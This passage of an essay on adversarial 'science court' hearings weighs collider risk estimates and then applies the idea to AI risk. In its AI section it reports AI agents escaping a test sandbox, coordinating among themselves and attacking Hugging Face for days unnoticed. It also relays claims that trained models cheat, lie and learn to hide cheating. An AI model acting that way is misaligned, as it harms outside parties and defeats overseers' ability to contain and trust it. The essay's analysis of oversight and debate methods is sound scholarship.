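| Moon | Iron hitting iron is a good model, even at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Heavy nuclei hitting iron are a good model, even at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron hitting iron is a good model, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only heavy nuclei hitting heavy nuclei count | no limit | no limit |
| Supernovae | The strangelet destroys a star quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
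| Supernovae | The strangelet destroys a star slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means only that the Moon's survival could not rule out a chance that high, not that anybody thought the chance was near that. Busza and his colleagues relied mainly on theory, which gave no number.

Even so, the Brookhaven group and Dar's group had both misread their own limits. The first version of the Brookhaven report set one limit at 1 in 10,000 and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But their limit allowed a 1 in 500 million chance of destroying the Earth each year, which adds up to about a 63 per cent chance over 500 million years.

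### Two teams or a review board

Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, but he was disturbed by how physicists discussed it. He thought many of his colleagues cared more about public relations than about getting the facts right. They had some reason to be nervous. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reports that an earlier scare of this kind led the FBI to put two physicists on its watch list for the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to academics.

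Calogero proposed that two groups of experts examine the experiment. A "blue team" would assess it as objectively as possible, while a "red team" would genuinely try to prove it dangerous. The blue team could then challenge the red team's case, for instance by showing that it needed too many far-fetched assumptions. The debate would inform whoever had to decide. Calogero understood that nuclear power stations were already assessed in a similar way, with the builder usually organising the blue team and the licensing authority the red team. He thought that all the published work on RHIC had been blue-team work.

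This is the closest anybody came to proposing a science court for colliders, but only the red team acts like a case manager. The blue team defends its own assessment while claiming to be neutral, and Kantrowitz had wanted to keep scientists from combining those roles. Kent described a more even arrangement, in which one team makes the case for safety and the other looks for flaws, but neither man asked for a panel of judges. Kent presented his first paper as a contribution from the second team, and said he was not trying to show that the risk was too large.

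In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who applied economics to law, suggested that Congress consider setting up a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He wrote in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists". According to Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), Posner offered his policies as hypothetical ones for discussion.

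A laboratory could not have refused to appear before Posner's board, so the board would have avoided the problem that defeated the governor of Minnesota. But it would have decided both how large a risk was and whether it was worth taking, two questions the 1976 task force wanted to keep separate. Its members would also have had to rely on others for the physics.

### RHIC under the 1976 rules

The Department of Energy paid for RHIC, so if it had arranged a science court in the autumn of 1999, it could have told Brookhaven to take part, as its predecessor had told the fusion scientists to do in 1977.

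Jaffe would have been a natural case manager for the laboratory. An opposing case manager is harder to name, because Kent, the laboratory's ablest critic, did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Wagner was more eager, but the organisers would have had to decide whether he could match a professional theorist. Kent could have taken the job if the question had been whether the evidence was good enough to rule out a disaster. That question would have put the burden of proof on the laboratory, as the law on food additives had put it on the maker of aspartame.

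Johnson doubted that anyone could find neutral experts. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and the anthropologist Sharon Traweek had described the rest of the field as a small community whose members know one another. All five members of the LHC safety group that CERN set up in 2007 came from its own Theory Division. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson wrote that every possible expert witness had a stake, either in a career or in their own survival.

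The task force's judges would not have been particle physicists, though. An astronomer who counts supernovae, a nuclear physicist who works at low energies and a statistician could have judged most of the cosmic-ray argument. Kent and Calogero are evidence that such people existed, since neither took part in the experiments and both knew enough to find faults in the reports. Judges for the most important claim would have been harder to find, because deciding whether negative strangelets can exist takes experience with the theory of quarks, and the people who have it are mostly the ones Johnson had in mind.

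The case managers would then have exchanged statements of fact. Some plausible ones, with the likely results, are:

- "If iron makes strangelets as readily as gold does, and if their speeds follow the pattern that the report assumes, the Moon's survival limits the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000." Kent could have accepted this, since it names the assumptions he questioned.
- "A strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light survives collisions with hydrogen in space." Dar's limit depended on this, and Kent thought it the weakest point. The judges could have said how well the behaviour of ordinary nuclei supports it.
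- "A strangelet with a negative charge cannot exist." The judges might have found this very unlikely to be false, but Dar and his colleagues had themselves written that physicists did not understand quarks well enough to say whether strangelets are stable.
- "The remaining risk leaves a comfortable margin of error." The judges would have struck this out.

Much of this happened without a court. Critics wrote to the Brookhaven group, which withdrew its reassurances about the limits within seven months. But Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of the group's report. He knew of no effort to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Under the 1976 rules, the organisers would have published the agreed statements at once, so officials would have seen the conditions attached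 to each number before the machine started.

Someone would still have had to decide how small a chance of disaster was acceptable, and nobody had settled that. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up. Calogero compared man-made risks with natural ones. An asteroid big enough to end human life hits Earth about once in 100 million years, and he would have accepted a man-made risk 10,000 times smaller, or one in a trillion a year. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the chance could be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

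These limits differ by a factor of more than a billion. The usual practice of American agencies is no guide either. Johnson (2016) points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that they often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Officials could hardly have chosen a limit in the weeks after a hearing, which is why Kent wanted them to agree on one well before any particular experiment.

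### When the safety argument is wrong

A panel might have reported that the chance of disaster was one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

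P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Ord and colleagues gave an example in which a report puts the chance of disaster at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, a disaster is still unlikely, and the reader gives that a chance of 1 in 1,000 too. The total is

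10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the report's number smaller would hardly change the answer.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers per 1,000 if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Dar's argument about supernovae had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 3 in 1,000. Experts have also been wrong when they knew that lives depended on their work. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

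The collider reports also had a flaw of this kind. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe the past from a planet that has survived. If collisions in space often destroyed planets, the few observers left would still find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this effect with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

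The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), because, as Ord and colleagues admitted, nobody has much idea what value to give it. For RHIC, a value of one in 1,000 looks high. If the cosmic-ray argument failed, the theoretical reasons for thinking that strangelets are positive, or do not exist, would remain. Someone who thought those reasons left a one in 100 million chance of disaster would get a second term of 10⁻¹¹, and the report's estimate of one in a billion would barely change. At a hearing, the case managers could have been asked about this value, and their answer would have been more useful than a more precise main calculation.

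"Probing the Improbable" (2010) works backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the LHC. If officials would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. The paper argues that it would be too bold to assume this without justification. A physicist could reply that almost any imagined disaster has a chance far below 0.15 per cent, but should then explain why, which the safety reports had not tried to do.

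The remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unconnected, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano used this approach in their paper on the LHC. They argued first that black holes should evaporate. Their second argument was that black holes which did not evaporate could not shed their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. Third, they argued that if both arguments were wrong, certain dense stars would not have survived as long as they have. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still disputed the conclusion, and they answered some of his points but not all.

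Calogero warned against too readily treating such arguments as independent. An unexpected feature of matter made of hundreds of quarks could make strangelets both more stable and easier to produce, in which case two reassuring estimates would be wrong for the same reason.

### What a verdict would be worth

A science court's verdict can be wrong too. The numbers in this example are invented to show how much that matters, and they are not estimates for any real collider. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the experiments that reach a panel would destroy the Earth, and that the panel is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the experiment is dangerous or harmless. For a million imaginary experiments the results would be:

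| | Panel says "safe" | Panel says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous experiments | 50 | 950 |
| 999,000 harmless experiments | 949,050 | 49,950 |
| Share that are really dangerous | about 5 in 100,000 | about 1.9 per cent |

After a "safe" verdict, the risk that the experiment will destroy the Earth is about 5 in 100,000, which amounts to about 430,000 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. After a "dangerous" verdict, the experiment is still about 98 per cent likely to be harmless, but no reasonable official would accept a 1.9 per cent chance of destroying the Earth, so he would have to cancel it.

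The panel's verdict changes the odds by a factor of 19, which is 95 divided by 5. That helps a lot when the odds start near even, as they did for many neutral people in the debate over COVID-19. It helps much less when they start at 1 in 1,000 and have to reach one in a billion. To bring the expected deaths down to 1,000 in this example, the panel would have to miss no more than about one danger in 8,000. Nobody could check whether a panel was that accurate, because it would never have judged enough dangerous experiments. Choosing the wrong standard of proof is also a greater worry here, since a panel that demanded strong evidence of danger would miss more than 5 per cent of dangers.

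With a lower starting risk of one dangerous experiment in a million, a "safe" verdict would leave about 430 expected deaths. That number is lower almost entirely because of the starting risk, which the panel did not supply.

Mazur's idea of putting the same question to several panels would help if they made different mistakes. Two panels that both said "safe" would then cut the 430,000 expected deaths to about 23,000. But the LHC's history suggests that reviewers often make the same mistakes. In 2007 one of its magnets broke apart in a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, as saying that four engineering reviews had also missed the error. Ord and colleagues thought that independent checks and opposing teams could often make errors rarer by several orders of magnitude. The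 magnet's failure is a reason to doubt that, at least when the checkers have the same training and nobody has the job of proving the design wrong.

### When a hearing is worth its cost

Someone who wanted a hearing could reply that its main use is to find the flaw in an argument. People have to trust the judges to accept a verdict of "safe", but other physicists can check a flaw for themselves once somebody has pointed it out. When Dar's group showed that debris from the Moon's surface moves too fast, anyone who understood this could see, without a panel's ruling, that the first argument was much weaker.

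At RHIC, letters and papers exposed the gaps about speed and decay within months, so a hearing would mostly have brought them out sooner and in front of officials. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom found took longer to come to light. Calogero had come close to it in 2000, remarking in passing that some possibilities must be excluded because otherwise nobody would be here to argue about them. A red team with the right to ask follow-up questions might have pursued the remark, but it might just as easily have let it go.

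Some rough arithmetic, again only an illustration, shows when the search is worth paying for. Suppose that a hearing costs $10 million, that the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the hearing would find half of such flaws in time for officials to stop the experiment. The value then depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed:

- At 1 in 1,000, the hearing prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $2,400 each.
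- At one in a million, it prevents about four, at $2.4 million each.
- At one in 100 million, it prevents 0.04, at about $240 million each.

American regulators commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, which puts the break-even point near one in four million. Counting future generations would lower it considerably, while counting the cost of delaying the experiment would raise it. The first case is also why a hearing can be a bargain even though its verdict is worth little. The hearing only has to catch some of the mistakes, and it costs little compared with what a mistake could cost.

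By the same arithmetic, anybody who describes a large enough disaster seems to deserve a hearing. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets his victim's wallet by promising an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bar for taking a warning seriously should fall as the harm grows, and its answer to the objection depends partly on who is raising the concern. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not end the world, but nobody can describe how it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. The strangelet scenario passes this test because physicists could name each step and say which ones they could not rule out.

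Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Honolulu in 2008 to halt American work on the LHC, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics. CERN is immune from legal process in France and Switzerland. Johnson argued that judges could handle such a case without deciding whether black holes evaporate. They could ask whether the theory was shaky, whether the calculations were careless, and whether the reviewers were credulous or had a stake in the answer. These questions concern P(not A), and a generalist can help answer them. For example, a judge can see that a laboratory's own staff wrote its safety report, or that the reasons given for safety have changed twice.

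A hearing is also much less useful if it comes too late for anyone to act on it. By July 1999 Brookhaven had nearly finished a machine that cost several hundred million dollars, and finding a flaw then would have meant abandoning the machine or explaining the flaw away. Calogero wanted the assessment done before the money was spent, and said he would be puzzled if a laboratory had spent less than a few per cent of the project's cost on it. For a $500 million machine, 2 per cent would have paid for the $10 million hearing before construction began.

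## Disputes over AI risk as a test of the procedure, 2018–2026

Sceptics about AI risk sometimes compare it with the collider scare. The *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, likened talk of "God-like AI" to the old stories about a "God machine" near Geneva that might make a black hole. The comparison omits the cosmic-ray evidence that made the collider question manageable. Nobody has a similar natural record for AI. The collider also stayed the same during the dispute, whereas an AI company may replace a model before an argument about it ends.

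By late 2026 nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a science court on AI risk, though a few proposals resemble one. Constantin, in *Who Wants Stricter Rules?*, uses "science court" to mean a public investigation, with arguments on both sides, into whether a researcher committed fraud. An article in Lawfare proposes that each AI developer set up a "court" of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to interpret the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judges would ask the questions themselves instead of hearing advocates, and they would rule on what the document means, not on whether a model is dangerous. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, build agreement among researchers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. That would address AI risk, but by the committee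 method that Kantrowitz wanted to replace.

### What a panel could rule on

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack went on for days, and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. People have since argued about what the agents did, what it implies about AI in ordinary use, and whether AI will lead to catastrophe. A panel of scientist-judges could judge some of these claims much better than others.

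METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A case manager could put those numbers into a statement of fact almost unchanged. A security engineer with no stake in AI could check the counts against computer logs once both sides had agreed on what counted as joining. Getting the logs would be harder. Under the 1976 plan, a government agency would give both sides its nonpublic files, but OpenAI holds these logs.

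It is less clear what the test implies about ordinary use. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He thought the attack had unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at complete control. The Korea Times article *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributed such incidents mostly to flaws in oversight and engineering, and recommended known remedies such as sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and continuous monitoring.

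Christiano was explaining why the agents tried the attack, and the newspaper was explaining why nothing stopped them, so both can be right, as both doses were in the radiation dispute. A mediator could probably get the two sides to agree that a properly built sandbox would have contained this attack. They would still disagree about whether agents with the same training would try something similar outside a test.

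Researchers could partly answer that by rebuilding the test in a sealed copy and counting the attempts. If they ran it 1,000 times and saw none, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate one set of 1,000 runs in 20 would show no attempts. A company whose agents did a million similar jobs a day might then see up to 3,000 attempts a day. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a result of zero could also mean that the model had learned when not to cheat. The judges could report the measured rate, its upper limit and the conditions of the test, but they would have to leave the claim "this will not happen in ordinary use" undecided.

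Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Common Dreams quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 per cent. The Korea Times replied that technical analyses had found extinction "all but implausible". Case managers would soon notice that Christiano and Hubinger were estimating different things, since people can survive a takeover and Christiano's figure assumes careless development. Even after the case managers had agreed on one event and one set of conditions, the judges would have to return the number as undecidable, because they would have no past takeovers to count and no physical law to apply.

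The judges could give a range of probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability misleads here because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with three faces you have seen, one of which has a star, and three you have not. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and giving both figures is more honest than picking one between them. For an AI takeover, the range might be too wide to help anybody, but the judges could also say which of the unknowns experiments could resolve. For example, researchers can test Christiano's claim that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for cheating.

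A science court would exclude much of the public argument over AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks well-known people's views into premises and labels each as factual, definitional or evaluative. One evaluative premise it attributes to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the idea that AI will destroy humanity, is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The task force's judges would have struck this out because it sets a standard of proof, the choice that Cranor found hidden in scientific convention. Another premise, which the paper labels factual, is that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. This would not have qualified as a statement of fact under the task force's 1976 standard either, since no experiment or observation shows how extraordinary a claim is.

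### Eight weeks of argument and little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the forecast. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. It published the results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presented them in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

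The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

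Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

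The two groups could each summarise the other's arguments well but still disagreed, whereas the experts in Mazur's trials had simply misunderstood each other.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own, which included avoiding attempts to shut them down. For the median pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An example in the study shows why even a good question narrows the gap so little. A concerned participant whose forecast is 25 per cent considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, his forecast drops to 6.2 per cent, but the more likely outcome is that it does not, and then his forecast rises slightly, to 29.7. A science court could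 rule on such a question in 2030 without bringing the two sides much closer.

The groups disagreed about the long run, including when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More fundamentally, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others. No experiment that a panel could recommend would settle which starting point is better.

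The gap shrank when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or in human well-being. The median sceptic then gave 30 per cent and the median concerned participant 40. Several sceptics also said that their own low forecasts were too high for comfort. One thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance. Anyone who agrees with him would want the same policy whichever of those figures a science court settled on.

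The group had only 22 participants, and selecting people because they disagree may also select people who are slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger surveys had similar results, however. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so judges could not have used their records to pick the better side.

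In 2026 the institute's regular panel agreed more closely about timing. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

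A later round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. It also covered smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime. A panel could check the cybercrime forecasts in a few years, and the participants could then see whose assumptions had held up.

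### Debates with AI advocates

A separate group of researchers has tested a procedure much like a science court, with AI systems as the advocates. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems would argue for opposite answers and a person would pick the winner, which would be rewarded in training.

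The plan rests on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one system's answer depends on a hundred steps, too many for the judge to check, the other system disputes one of them. The first system then breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until the judge has only one small point to check. The 2018 paper showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could in principle get correct answers to much harder questions than he could answer alone.

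"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of an image recognised the digit 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

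In these experiments the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so part of the gain came from passing it on. Judges in a science court would see all the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this more relevant case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One AI model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another criticized the answer, and a weaker model that could see the problem and the answer judged whether the answer was right. They compared this judge with one that heard only the first model defending its answer.

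The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But hearings with human case managers and judges also seem likely to achieve little if the case managers know no more than the judges, or if the judges merely record that the experts disagree.

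In this experiment, one written criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This gives some support to arguing in writing, which Kantrowitz was leaning towards in 1976. It does not show whether cross-examination forces people to admit what they do not know, which was Weinberg's reason for wanting it, because every problem had a known answer.

Scientists and officials also bring their own opinions to a dispute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who held different beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while a single adviser arguing one side lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Judges who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most, at 15.2 per cent. In debates, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1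 per cent for human judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. One was the history of supersonic airliners, on which Kantrowitz had once wanted a hearing. The experimenters arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief, for instance that such aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

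The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people whose votes counted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

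The results for people are encouraging, since debate moved them towards the truth and a lone adviser did not. But 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin, and in the collider example even a panel that was right 95 per cent of the time left too much risk. The volunteers were laymen who read six short statements, so trained judges with weeks to prepare should do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

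The adviser in this experiment argued for the false answer half the time, which an honest expert would not do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes the comparison harder for debate by letting a good model argue for the answer it rates as correct. The paper reports no known published test in which a supervision method had helped human judges more than consulting such a model. Debate may therefore be worth using mainly when nobody can tell whether the adviser is honest. Officials who hear about AI risk from the companies that sell AI are often in that position.

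Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. When Carro and colleagues made panels of AI judges reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mostly because panels that had begun with a correct majority abandoned it. Only panels of different models gained from discussion. So three scientist-judges would probably do well to write down their findings separately before they confer, and to publish any differences.

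### The bodies that already review AI

Several bodies already do part of a science court's work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report 2026, the second edition of a review by more than 100 experts. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's yearly report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, much as the task force wanted a science court to do in 1976.

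Other checks take place inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place in its laboratory. Companies also let outsiders review their risk assessments. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning, and it published its review.

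| | Named opponent | Questioning | Neutral judge | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 science court | Yes, a case manager for each side | Yes, in public | Yes, approved by both sides | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Reviewers comment on drafts | No, the writers weigh the evidence | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | No | Among members | No, the members weigh the evidence | Yes, every year |
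| Evaluators inside laboratories | No | Yes, in private | Partly, since they work there by invitation | Depends on their agreement with the company |
| Outside review of a company's risk report | Partly, since the reviewer may disagree | Yes, in private | No, the critic is also the judge | Yes, in METR's case |

Most of these bodies publish something, but none assigns anyone to argue publicly against the finding. METR's review comes closest, though METR was both critic and judge.

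The Korea Times offered the lack of expert consensus on extinction from AI as a reason for calm, citing the International AI Safety Report among its evidence. But the lack of consensus also means that experts have not agreed extinction is unlikely. In a science court, an opposing advocate would have pointed this out, and the judges would have had to record which underlying claims the experts disputed. The UN panel or the next edition of the report could try this with little effort by asking one critic to challenge a single chapter and publishing the exchange.

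### Whether anyone would take part

Like the winning side in Mazur's trials, an AI company with a product on sale has little to gain from a hearing. A published finding against it could also be used in a lawsuit.

OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk suggests how a company may behave when the forum has consequences. OpenAI asked the court to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company's lawyers called his views "dystopian," "speculative," and "alarmist". Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, lawyers routinely try to exclude the other side's experts, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that worries about an AI race were not relevant to the suit, which weakens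 this evidence. OpenAI might treat a hearing on a narrow technical question differently, particularly if its rivals also had to attend.

The companies are also unusual defendants, because many of their employees agree with the critics. Anthropic acknowledged in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Korea Times reported. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, said that concern about extinction generally rises with seniority, according to Common Dreams. A case manager for the companies would have to explain these statements. Academics who doubt that AI will advance that fast are the natural opponents of Christiano's forecast, and they could appear without anyone's permission. The 1976 rules provided for only two sides, so the organisers would still have to decide where to place a company that is building a technology it thinks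 might kill everyone.

A hearing on AI systems in general, with academics on both sides, could therefore go ahead without the companies, but a hearing on the Hugging Face attack would need their logs. A law could compel them to hand over such evidence. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill that would require developers to hire government-licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and recommend changes. The draft did not force companies to follow the recommendations, although a congressional aide said that a later version would. An auditor with that power would, like Posner's proposed board for colliders, decide policy as well as facts. House Democrats and, reportedly, Republican leaders were unenthusiastic about the bill. Meanwhile, executives had agreed at the White House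 to voluntary outside audits.

### Eight times in a year

The other obstacle is the speed at which AI models improve. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can finish half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, was doubling every four months or slightly longer. If the length doubles every four months, a panel that began a year-long hearing when the best model could manage a task of two working days would report when the best model could manage one of sixteen.

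The result depends heavily on the trend and on the length of the hearing. Task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during a hearing.

| Length of hearing | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
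| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | 256 |

Two years is how long the federal panel on breast implants took. Two months is how long the adversarial collaboration on AI risk ran.

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. But some findings would go out of date much sooner than others. If judges found that a particular model had broken into a company's computers, that would stay true, and later models could probably do the same. A finding that no model could do it might last only until the next release. Under Kantrowitz's rule a finding stands until new evidence arises, so officials could keep relying on a reassuring finding that was no longer true. A panel could date every finding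 that models cannot do something, list the models tested, and let officials treat the finding as void once a more capable model appeared.

A standing panel, which Kantrowitz wanted in 1975, would save the months it takes to find judges and get both sides to approve them. However, it would give AI companies a fixed group of people to try to win over. The judges' knowledge might also go out of date, and keeping up with the field would make them less like outsiders. Regularly replacing some of the members would help with both problems.

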